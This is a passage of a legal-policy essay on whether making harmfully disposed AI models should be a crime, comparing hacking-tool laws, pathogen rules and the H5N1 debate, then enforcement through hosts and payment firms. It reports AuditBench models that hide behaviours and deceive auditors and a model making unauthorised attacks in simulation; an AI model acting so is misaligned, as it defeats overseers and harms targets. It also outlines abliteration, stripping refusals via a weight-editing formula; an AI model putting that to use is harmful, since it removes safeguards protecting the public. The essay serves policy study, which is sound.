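The main treaty on hacking tools is the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, reprinted with its official explanation in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). Article 6 requires member countries to criminalize producing, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" certain computer offences, such as breaking into a system or damaging its data. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intended someone to commit such an offence with the program.

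The drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise between two simpler rules, and they expected it to exclude most dual-use tools. They had considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could hardly ever have proved a case under that rule. They had also considered covering every program, which would have made guilt depend on intent alone.

Article 6 also explicitly exempts people whose purpose isn't criminal, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Testers don't strictly need this exemption, because they don't intend anyone to commit a crime, but they can show it to a suspicious employer or police officer. A country can opt out of most of Article 6, and the United States did so for tools that damage data or disrupt systems.

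Britain's version is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006. Under the current text, *Computer misuse offences*, making or adapting an "article" is a crime only if the maker intends it for a computer offence. Supplying one is also a crime if the supplier believes it is "likely to be used" for such an offence. The maximum sentence is two years. As in the Fraud Act, an article can be data, such as a model's weights, and need not have been designed for crime. The section has no exemption for testing, although prosecutors are advised to consider whether the tool is widely used for legitimate purposes.

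Germany's section 202c, in force since 2007, punishes anyone who prepares a computer crime by making, obtaining or distributing a program "whose purpose" is to commit one. Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this made their ordinary work or computer use illegal. One managed a firm that tested clients' security, sometimes with malicious programs from hacker forums. Another was a Berlin professor who gave his students tools such as nmap, which maps the computers on a network, and let anyone download them from his home page. He knew a few students had misused them. The third used nmap on his own Linux computer.

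In BVerfG (2009), the court turned all three away because the offence did not apply to what they were doing. It held that the offence covers a program only if someone wrote or modified it intending to commit computer crimes with it. That intention must also show outwardly, either in the program's design or in the way its maker advertises and distributes it. The professor's tools were suitable for crime but not made for that purpose, so the offence didn't cover them.

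Some of the security firm's programs probably had a criminal purpose, but the firm used them only with its clients' consent and so wasn't preparing a crime. The court suggested that the manager could reduce any remaining risk by keeping records of that consent. The court also warned, in a point that matters for open-weight models, that someone who obtains malicious software for a lawful reason can still become guilty by posting it freely online if they expect strangers to commit crimes with it and accept that outcome.

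The laws therefore differ in the mental state they require of a defendant. American prosecutors usually rely on the general rule against aiding and abetting, which is in the last row for comparison.

| Law | State of mind for making a tool | State of mind for supplying a tool | Must the tool itself have a criminal purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Intends a computer offence | Intends a computer offence | Yes, primarily |
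| Britain, section 3A | Intends a computer offence | Intends one, or believes one is likely | No |
| Germany, section 202c | Expects a computer offence and accepts it | Expects a computer offence and accepts it | Yes |
| United States, aiding and abetting | Intends to help a crime that someone then commits | Intends to help a crime that someone then commits | No |

British law has the broadest restrictions on supplying hacking tools. The Berlin professor would have faced more legal risk in London because he gave out tools that he knew a few people misused. The hobbyist in case C would face a similar risk there after posting a stripped GLM-5.3, which can write working exploits. A German court would probably treat that model as a dual-use tool unless the hobbyist had advertised it for crime, while a British court would ask whether the hobbyist believed that someone was likely to use it to break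 into a computer.

If the laboratory in case A trains a model to attack computers, it is safe under all of these laws because it doesn't intend or expect anyone to commit a crime. Publishing the weights, as in B, is riskier in Britain, where a prosecutor could use even a responsible warning about misuse as evidence of what the laboratory believed. The firm in D is fairly safe as long as its customers attack only systems whose owners have agreed. If the seller in E had tuned the model for hacking instead of fraud, he would be guilty in Britain and Germany as soon as he made it, and in the United States once a customer committed a crime that he meant to help.

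### What proved guilt in the NanoCore case

In late 2012 Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, began writing NanoCore, a program that lets someone control another computer remotely. A school's technician could use it to repair a computer, but a thief could also use it to steal passwords or turn on the owner's webcam. Huddleston sold it for $25 on HackForums, the site where WormGPT's maker later advertised. Federal agents searched his house in December 2016 and arrested him two months later.

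In The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*, Huddleston said that he had meant NanoCore for schools, support firms and parents. He told customers not to commit crimes with it, disabled the copies of those who did, and removed the features for stealing passwords and recording keystrokes, which annoyed some buyers. Security experts who had examined NanoCore said that nothing in the code disproved his account.

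Krebs on Security (2017) reports that prosecutors instead cited group chat logs and Huddleston's dealings with Zachary Shames, who sold a program that secretly recorded people's keystrokes. Huddleston had supplied Shames with Net Seal, a licensing system he wrote that checks whether a customer has paid for a program. According to the indictment, Shames made at least a thousand payments to Huddleston, and more than 3,000 buyers used Shames's program to get into over 16,000 computers. Running the payment system for a hacker made it hard for Huddleston to present himself as an enemy of hackers.

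Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017, so a jury never weighed this evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) reports that he admitted intending his products for malicious use and received 33 months in prison for aiding and abetting computer intrusions. It also reports that people used NanoCore to infect, or try to infect, tens of thousands of computers. *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia, puts the number at over 100,000.

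His own admission about his intent therefore settled the case. No court decided whether selling a dual-use program on a hackers' forum, knowing what many of the buyers wanted, would have been enough to convict him. The author of a similar program, LuminosityLink, admitted knowing that some of his 6,000 or more customers would use it to break into computers. But he had also advertised it in a section of HackForums for hacking tools, and he too pleaded guilty. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Daily Beast that convictions over dual-use technology typically require "a pretty clear intent to promote the criminal use".

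An investigator would probably learn as little about intent from a model's weights as these experts did from NanoCore's code. Chat logs, payments and advertisements would be just as useful against the seller in E. But the hobbyist in C posts a file on an ordinary website and never speaks to the people who download it, and so creates almost no such evidence.

### Whether the laws deterred research

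People who work in computer security have complained about these laws for nearly twenty years. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the Constitutional Court that section 202c had caused great uncertainty among companies, researchers and employees, and that criminals could still get the same tools from abroad. In response to the new law, a few German developers took tools offline or moved their projects to other countries.

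The ruling should have reassured most of them, but doesn't seem to have done so completely. A draft amendment to a parliamentary inquiry's report, Bundestag (2013), says that security firms and universities were still unsure what they could do, and recommends a review of the offences. Nobody seems to have measured how much research the law prevented, and most of the evidence is testimony from people who wanted the law changed. They may still be right, because research that is quietly abandoned leaves little other evidence.

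Security researchers have better-documented problems with laws against unauthorized access to computers. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he found in a company's software to view a database that exposed the details of about 700,000 customers. In a 2020 survey by techUK, a trade body, and CyberUp, a British campaign to reform such laws, about 80% of security professionals said they worried about breaking the law in their work. Both the fine and the survey mainly concerned access to other people's computers. Someone who fine-tunes a model on their own machine doesn't need such access, so the survey is a poor guide to how many AI researchers a law on making models would deter.

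The reforms have mostly dealt with access too. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Belgium in 2023 and Portugal in December 2025 gave researchers legal protection if they meet conditions such as promptly reporting the flaws they find. Germany's justice ministry drafted a similar protection in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed days later and the draft did not become law. In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defence.

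American copyright law forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and it has recommended one for good-faith security research since 2015. In the 2024 round, researchers who test AI asked for another exemption to bypass the locks on generative AI systems and study bias and other harmful outputs.

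The Office accepted that the research was valuable but refused to recommend the exemption. It concluded that the copyright rule wasn't the researchers' obstacle, since many of their methods, such as typing unusual prompts, didn't appear to involve breaking a digital lock. Their difficulty was that companies could suspend their accounts for violating the terms of service, and an exemption from copyright law wouldn't have stopped that.

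The refusal seems legally correct, but it left outside testers of closed models without the protection they wanted. The refusal hardly affects people who alter open-weight models, because downloading a published file doesn't require bypassing access controls. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Purpose and licensing in the rules on pathogens

Countries that join the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that they can't justify by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory can therefore grow anthrax, but a country whose army grows tonnes of it for bombs breaks the treaty. Because the rule depends on purpose rather than a list of forbidden organisms, it also covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1975.

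The Biological Weapons Convention's ban depends on purpose, which is easy to lie about, and the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years, partly at institutes that claimed to be doing civilian work.

American criminal law follows the treaty. Developing a biological agent for use as a weapon can bring life imprisonment. Since 2001, possessing an agent has also been a crime if its type or quantity isn't reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose, such as "bona fide research." The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the defendant planned to hurt people, but does have to prove that no peaceful purpose reasonably justified what the defendant had.

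Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens after someone killed five people by mailing anthrax spores in 2001. A 2002 law requires any laboratory that holds one of several dozen especially dangerous agents to register with the government and admit inspectors, and the FBI vets the staff. A scientist who keeps plague bacteria without registering commits a crime even if the research is peaceful. Licensing may not prevent misuse by people who are allowed to handle these agents, though. The FBI concluded that the sender of the anthrax was a scientist at an army laboratory who was authorized to work with it.

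Other rules cover how laboratories work. There are four biosafety levels, and the organism and the planned experiment determine which one applies. Level 1 is an ordinary laboratory bench for harmless microbes. At level 3, used for work on tuberculosis, air flows inwards so that germs don't drift out. At level 4, used for viruses such as Ebola, people typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

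A university that takes money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, must also have a biosafety committee to oversee work with altered genetic material. The university must report serious accidents and violations within 30 days, and some exposures immediately (NIH, 2026). In August 2026, NIH proposed extending the policy to all biohazards, including natural germs that cause human disease. These rules are conditions of funding, so an institution that takes no NIH money can avoid them.

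Such rules can make research more expensive even when they don't stop it. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared studies of anthrax and Ebola from before and after the new American laws. The number of papers and scientists had grown because the government was also spending far more on the field. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much as before. The laws may not account for all of that increase, since a sudden rise in funding can also make research less efficient.

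### The H5N1 experiments

The closest precedent for building a model organism is a pair of experiments on bird flu. By 2011 the H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, nearly all of them from birds. Scientists disagreed about whether it could ever pass easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately tried to make it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both had US government funding.

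Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations that they suspected would help. They then put the virus into a ferret's nose, took a sample a few days later and put that into the next ferret, until the virus had been through ten animals. By the end it could infect ferrets in neighbouring cages, with as few as five mutations. Kawaoka's team put an altered H5 protein on the 2009 swine flu virus and got a hybrid that also spread through the air. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die, so the result was less alarming than some headlines suggested, but nobody could be sure what either virus would do in people.

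Supporters of the work argued that health officials needed to know whether the danger was real and which mutations to watch for in wild birds. Critics replied that the teams had created the thing everyone feared, that laboratories have accidents, and that a list of mutations would help terrorists more than officials, who couldn't do much about a mutated virus in a distant flock.

In December 2011 a panel that advises the American government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The next month, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted a year. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the panel changed its mind and supported publication, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal.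 Both papers came out in full by that summer.

The viruses already existed when the panel met, so its members could only debate what to do about the papers. An adviser who thought the experiments were a mistake could at most recommend withholding the methods. A rule on model organisms that applied only when a laboratory wanted to publish, as in case B, would likewise take effect too late for anyone to decide whether the model should be built.

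### American policy since then

American officials drew roughly this lesson and moved the review earlier, to when scientists apply for funding. After several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the government paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Such work is one kind of gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger ability. In 2017 the government lifted the pause and set up a committee to review risky proposals one by one. A broader policy in May 2024 added more reviews, many of which universities would have run themselves.

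President Trump replaced that policy shortly before it was due to take effect. His executive order of 5 May 2025 told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order allowed 120 days to write the new policy, but the White House approved it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), goes beyond review. It states that in some cases the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks and nobody should do the research "in any circumstance". It bans federal funding for seven kinds of work, according to a Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade the immune system and recreating an extinct one such as the 1918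 flu. Fouchier and Kawaoka probably couldn't get federal funding for their experiments today.

A new government board will review proposals that might fall into the banned categories. Offenders can lose existing grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. It adds that the policy exempts essential medical products and doesn't yet apply to privately funded work, for which officials will look into further rules or legislation.

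Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the policy also has officials identify dangerous work by what the research might lead to, whereas earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new approach covers dangerous experiments on unlisted pathogens, but it requires scientists to predict results that their experiments are meant to discover.

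Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to frighten people away from all infectious-disease research. The 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 give their worries some support. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and Huxiu reports that they will stay suspended under the new policy.

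A ban on harmfully disposed models based on their possible consequences would have the same problem. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and didn't choose the broad misbehaviour that followed. The American government has not imposed such a ban on AI used in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor such research, including work done entirely on computers, and that the policy doesn't prohibit funding it.

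### How well the two precedents fit AI

Anyone can easily copy a model's weights, as they can a hacking tool. Huddleston's customers broke NanoCore's licence checks and gave the program away, and he then couldn't switch their copies off. A virus multiplies by itself, but a person who wants one must get a sample or build it, keep it alive and avoid catching it. Licensing works partly because these steps are difficult. The H5N1 papers are a better comparison for case B than the viruses are, because papers are also easy to copy. But a reader would still need a laboratory to make the virus, whereas a downloaded model needs only a computer to run.

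At worst, a pathogen could do far more harm than most of these models. The 1918 flu killed tens of millions of people. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage by a US government estimate, and very few hacking tools cause nearly that much. A stripped 8-billion-weight model or a chatbot tuned for romance scams could do about as much harm as the less dangerous hacking tools, and an AuditBench model that becomes too upbeat could do even less. Rules as strict as those for pathogens would make sense only for a model that could really help someone start an epidemic, or perhaps one that could carry out large attacks by itself. In 2025, OpenAI's maliciously tuned gpt-oss did not reach the company's threshold for the first of these capabilities, but later models might.

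Pathogens and models also differ in how accidents happen. An infected technician can start an outbreak without meaning to, which is why biosafety rules apply even to careful people with good motives. A stripped model on a laptop does nothing until someone prompts it. A model like Hacker-Opus, which made unauthorised attacks in simulation, is closer to a pathogen. Containment rules modelled on the biosafety levels seem sensible for that sort of experiment, since cutting off a model's internet access is much like sealing a virus in a room.

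A harmful model is harder to identify than a dangerous pathogen or a hacking tool. A laboratory can sequence a virus and compare it with known ones, and an analyst can often work out what a hacking tool does by reading or running it, if not why its author wrote it. Analysts can't read a model's weights in that way, and its behaviour may change with the question or the pressure it is under. In AuditBench, every model had a hidden behaviour, but the investigating agent usually failed to find it through ordinary conversation. A legal definition based on the item itself, such as a list of banned organisms, would therefore work less well for models than for pathogens or hacking tools.

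Pathogen research also has institutions that a government can license. A few hundred registered laboratories do the most dangerous work in the United States, and most of them depend on public money that officials can withdraw. Some AI research is similarly concentrated, with the most capable model organisms coming from a handful of companies and well-funded groups. But the people who remove safeguards from models use many small, separate accounts and usually have no grant to lose.

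Security testers haven't needed licences because the owner of a computer can consent to an attack on it. That consent distinguishes a tester from a criminal hacker, and it adequately covers the firm in D as long as the customers test only their clients' systems. But no one can consent on behalf of everyone a published model might be used against, so consent does little to help with B or C.

Defensive research is the strongest reason for permitting hacking tools, because testers have to attack a system to find out whether it is safe. Model organisms have a similar justification, and Anthropic's saboteur models exposed a real defect in an audit the company was using. The benefits of the H5N1 work are more disputed, since officials still can't reliably predict a pandemic from a list of mutations. AI researchers can also often test an auditing method by hiding something harmless in a model. Fouchier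 and Kawaoka mostly lacked a harmless alternative, because learning whether a deadly flu can spread through the air requires making one that does.

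## Whether a prohibition could be enforced

A law on harmfully disposed models would be fairly easy to enforce against a company that sells one openly, but nearly impossible against someone who makes one at home and tells nobody. Most makers fall between the two, working in private and then posting the result on a public site under an invented name. The best chance of stopping them is usually through the companies that host, run or take payment for their models.

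### From a private computer to a paid service

Suppose the hobbyist in C strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and posts the result, strangers copy it, and a company sells access to one of the copies.

| Stage | What an authority could see | Whom it could identify | What it could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping at home | Nothing without searching the computer | Nobody | Seizure of the computer, if it had grounds for a search |
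| Posting on a public site | The file, its description and an account name | The host, and perhaps the uploader | Removal, closure of the account, disclosure of records |
| Copying by strangers | Public copies with recognisable names | The hosts, and perhaps some uploaders | Removal of each public copy, but not of private ones |
| Selling access | Advertisements, prices and the service itself | Usually the company and its managers | Closure, fines, disclosure of business records |

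Nobody outside the hobbyist's home would notice the stripping, which NPR reports can take as little as a few minutes. The hobbyist must first download the original model, but many other people download it too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of the larger gpt-oss model alone at more than 3 million a month.

The first evidence appears when someone posts the model online. The model-hosting company Hugging Face has an office in Brooklyn, so an American court can order it to delete the file and hand over its records on the uploader. Those records may contain only a throwaway email address and the location of a rented server abroad.

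Once strangers have copied a model, finding the hobbyist who made it no longer solves the problem. But three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that Garcia and colleagues counted, and most casual users need a compressed copy. Closing a few busy accounts would therefore inconvenience many of these users, at least until other accounts took their place.

A prohibition would be easiest to enforce against the company at the end of the chain. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that Abliteration runs its stripped GLM-5.3 itself and doesn't offer the weights for download. If a court ordered the company to switch the model off, its customers would have no copy to run. But they could switch to AllModels, which offers stripped GLM-5.3 from several providers, and a court would have to act against each provider.

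### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's rules depend mostly on what a model is for. Its policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but as Stokel-Walker points out, removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for those purposes. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of websites' terms, the company also keeps the right to moderate content outside its listed categories. It could therefore remove every model whose safeguards have been stripped without changing its rules.

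In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that the account Audnai had posted under a name ending in "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". A month later, the same account still offered an abliterated GLM-5.3 without "for-offensive-cyber" in its name, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another account's version, also still available, was "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not others. If it removed the model because of its name, uploaders can keep similar models online by giving them less explicit names.

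A stricter Hugging Face rule requires users, before uploading anything, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The hobbyist in C may well break this rule, since the stripped models that Tech Against Terrorism tested complied with nearly every request. But Hugging Face doesn't seem to apply the rule to stripped models, since thousands of them are on the site.

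Hugging Face adopted the rule under pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which had warned the company that Australians were using models from its site to make sexual images of children. The company must now act when it learns that an uploader has broken the rule, or eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety says the rule applies to all account holders, although ConductAtlas labels it as applying to Australian users. Either way, a regulator in a fairly small market got a foreign host to change its terms without identifying any uploaders.

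Hugging Face does not appear to have a separate rule for research models. It blocked GPT-4chan in 2022 after an outcry, but it hosts the AuditBench models, which deliberately deceive auditors. Hosting them seems consistent with a policy based on what models are designed to do, because a model with a hidden tendency to flatter isn't designed to do anything the policy forbids. It would be harder to defend hosting a model like Hacker-Opus, which is disposed to attack other organisations' systems.

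Enforcement relies heavily on complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion. The uploader can answer the complaint there, but other users can also see that the model may be removed and download it first.

### What happened to banned image models

Image models provide the best evidence of what happens after a removal. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. It deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that by July users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, and that an archive site helped visitors find them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still there more than a week later.

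A large number of the models Civitai deleted reappeared on a second site within about two months, but they were only about a tenth of the total deleted. Removal seems to have worked better than people who call it pointless would expect, though there may be uncounted copies on other sites. It would have worked better if both sites had applied the same rule at the same time.

Hugging Face also runs some models for visitors, through pages called Spaces. The non-profit AI Forensics examined nearly 500 Spaces and found that 3% showed signs of checking their outputs and none checked what users typed or uploaded. Senator Maggie Hassan cited these findings in a July 2026 letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, which it did not advertise for sexual use. Sexual requests made up 73% of those the Spaces received, and nearly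 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

The company has reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform isn't technically possible. That may be true, since other people write the programs that run there. But the company could require the operators of popular image tools to add their own filters, as a few already do. Regulators have better grounds for demanding this than for making a host inspect every stored file, because the company supplies the computers that generate the illegal images.

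Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's commissioner for children has referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator. Australia's arrangement is simpler because eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) makes a "model distribution platform" a separate category with its own duties, which avoids disputes over whether such a site is more like a publisher or a shop.

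### What the weights can prove

An investigator who has the model file can easily test for missing refusals by sending a few hundred harmful requests to both the suspect model and the original and comparing how often they comply. Hidden faults are much harder to prove. The auditing agent in AuditBench often missed them even with its best tool, and a court would want more reliable evidence than that before convicting anyone.

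The weights can sometimes also show that a change was deliberate. In the simplest version of abliteration, the editor takes each grid of weights *W* that feeds into the model's internal space and replaces it with

*W*′ = *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*,

where *r* is the refusal direction, written as a column of numbers with length 1. An examiner who subtracts the original grid from the edited one is left with −*r r*ᵀ*W*, in which every column is a multiple of *r*. Finding the same direction in layer after layer would be very hard to explain as an accident. A careless business that wore down a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data wouldn't leave this pattern.

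Newer tools make the pattern harder for an examiner to detect because they edit different layers by different amounts, and compressing the model adds rounding errors that blur it. Removing refusals by fine-tuning leaves no such clear signature.

Tracing a model to its source is easier when the investigator already suspects a particular source. Casper and colleagues report that checking whether two models are related takes few resources, but that mapping the relationships among all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods are also less reliable when a model blends several parents or its maker deliberately hides where it came from. Even a successful trace would identify only the original model, such as Llama, and not the person who altered it.

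Developers can hide identifying marks, called watermarks, in a model. But Casper and colleagues note that marks meant to show which model produced a text can become undetectable after routine changes such as compression or fine-tuning. A watermark might help catch a reseller who doesn't bother to alter the model, but it is unlikely to connect a phishing email to a stripped and compressed model run at home.

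### Inferring what the maker wanted

If an offence depends on intent, most of the evidence will come from outside the model. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* policy is a reasonable guide to what to look for. It bans projects designed for or promoting certain uses of AI, such as making child abuse material or violent extremist propaganda. To decide whether a project breaks the rule, GitHub considers the project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links to other sites, and the kind of support its makers give.

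A prosecutor could use the same list, though a criminal court would demand stronger proof than a website would. Boasts about ransomware tests on a web page are useful evidence, but a security tester might also make them. A message explaining to a customer how to avoid the police would be much stronger evidence.

Training data can be just as revealing. A folder of thousands of romance scams would be strong evidence against the seller in E, but the police would probably have to seize the seller's computer to find it. Laboratories often publish their training data and explain in a paper which fault they meant to create. If the offence covered anyone who intentionally made a deceptive model, it would be easiest to prove against researchers who publish work on detecting such models.

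### Foreign makers, payments and rented computers

Many makers will live outside the country that wants to prosecute them. Countries that belong to the Budapest Convention can ask one another to preserve and hand over computer records, which helps if the uploader used a real name or a personal internet connection. Extradition is harder, because countries often refuse it unless the conduct is a crime in both places. Federal law doesn't clearly forbid an American hobbyist from removing a model's safeguards, so a European country that made this a crime could probably arrest the hobbyist only if they traveled there.

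A country can still put pressure on a business that wants customers there. Australia's eSafety regulator sent an official warning to a British company whose "nudify" services were getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, and the company withdrew them from Australia. Determined users can disguise their location, but most schoolchildren looking for such an app will probably give up or find a worse one.

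Payment companies can act faster than regulators, as Civitai found. A firm like the one in D would struggle to serve businesses if it couldn't take ordinary payments. This would matter less to the seller in E, since criminal sellers often take cryptocurrency, and it wouldn't affect the hobbyist in C, who charges nothing. Payment companies also decide privately, so a lawful seller who loses an account may never learn why.

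Cloud providers, which rent out computers, matter mainly for the largest models. Even compressed to half a byte each, the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3 take up

(320 × 10^9) × 0.5 bytes = 160 gigabytes,

which is far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Some expensive home machines could hold the model, but most people who want to use it will need a rented computer or a paid service. The provider may then know who the customer is. It won't usually know what the customer is doing, because stripping a model looks much like any other research job and inspecting customers' files would alarm hospitals and banks. At about $1,200, the job is also too small to stand out. The most a law could sensibly ask is that providers check identities, keep records and cut off customers named in a court order.

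### Building models that are harder to misuse

A government could instead ask developers to publish models that are less dangerous after someone alters them. One way is to train models to resist alteration. Researchers measure this resistance in training steps, each of which processes a small batch of examples and then adjusts the model's weights.

Safeguards against retraining have performed poorly so far. Casper and colleagues found that attackers have consistently needed only dozens of training steps to undo leading methods for safety training and for making models "unlearn" knowledge. The best methods last several hundred steps when outside researchers attack them. Inventors often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but one step can use dozens of examples, so their results may be closer to those of outside researchers than they appear.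 Methods that resist attack longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Removing dangerous material before training has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, although it also removed many harmless documents.

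That is a big improvement, but the attack is still cheap. By the usual formula it takes about

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19

operations, which one modern data-centre chip could finish overnight. Casper and colleagues think that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. The real obstacle is probably getting hold of enough good text on biological weapons and knowing which parts of it are right, and they say that nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle this is.

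Users can also get around the filter without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss, so its success evidently depends on how it is done.

The larger limitation is that filtering removes knowledge, not a disposition. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for whole fields of science but doesn't durably protect against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. Somebody could still strip a filtered model's refusals in minutes. The model would then agree to help with a biological weapon but do it badly, which is a real gain in safety. It would write romance scams as well as before, because they require no rare knowledge. Hacking falls somewhere in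 between, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

Few developers seem to be trying to make their open-weight models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten leading families of open-weight models released in 2025, one from each of the most-downloaded developers. Six developers mentioned filtering or otherwise choosing data for safety, only gpt-oss's developer reported testing for deliberate tampering, and none mentioned training models to resist it. Some developers may have done more than they documented. A legal duty to filter training data would at least apply to a small number of companies that regulators can find, though it would not affect models already published.

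### Open sale and private making

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) argues that legislators should ask whether people can comply with an AI rule and whether compliance would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. A ban on open commercial sale does fairly well by this standard. Sellers can comply by ending sales, and inspectors can check by trying to buy a model. The ban would also matter most for very large models stripped of their safeguards, which are the most dangerous and the hardest to run without someone else's computers. This advantage will shrink as home computers improve and smaller models become more capable.

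Some sellers would move to hidden forums and take cryptocurrency. They would lose customers who don't know where to look, and they would be no harder for the police to find than they are now. The bigger risk is that a seller replaces a service, which a court can shut down, with a file of model weights that customers keep. A law that treated selling weights more severely than selling supervised access would give sellers a reason not to do this.

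A ban on making such models privately does badly by the same standard. People could easily comply, but the authorities could almost never tell whether they had. They would mostly discover violations when searching a computer for another reason. Such searches are fairly common in child abuse cases, where police already seize computers to look for images, so Britain's image-generator offence may prove more enforceable than a general ban. Police seldom have a reason to search the computer of someone whose only offence is removing a chatbot's safeguards.

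Registration wouldn't help much either. Guha and colleagues warn that registration schemes for AI would face evasion and an unmanageable number of entries, and hobbyists who ignore a ban would also ignore a requirement to register. Those who would obey are laboratories, universities and companies with lawyers, so a ban on privately creating these models would stop far more research than crime unless it exempted them.

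## The case for and against a general offence

A general offence would make it a crime to make any harmfully disposed model, whatever the kind of harm. The argument for one has five premises:

1. Making such a model raises the expected amount of harm.
2. The person who makes it is to blame for the added risk.
3. Existing crimes apply too late or don't reach the maker.
4. The law can separate unlawful making from lawful work.
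5. The benefit of the offence exceeds its cost.

Each of the five premises is true of someone, but often not of the same person. The seller in E is the most to blame, the hobbyist in C may do more damage, and the researchers in A and B are the easiest to identify. An offence is justified only against people for whom all five premises hold.

### How much harm the making adds

Tech Against Terrorism's testers got nearly everything they asked for from two stripped models, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds the open sale of such models alarming. But an offence prevents harm only if these models add to what criminals would do anyway. Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, thinks the models add about as much as a search engine.

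The disagreement depends on how many criminals get a stripped model only because someone uploaded it, and on how capable that model is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people download a stripped model and ten of them want it for a crime. If nine of the ten would otherwise have found another copy or run Heretic themselves, the upload adds one criminal. If the model is as large and expensive to strip as GLM-5.3, perhaps only five would have managed without the upload, so it adds five criminals, each with a far more capable tool.

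A law would apply to every uploader, so it could have an effect even if, as Weidmann's side can argue, removing any single upload achieves little because so many others exist. If the law deterred most uploaders, people who can't or won't run Heretic would have far fewer copies to choose from. Alan Woodward, the Surrey security researcher, worries mainly about those people.

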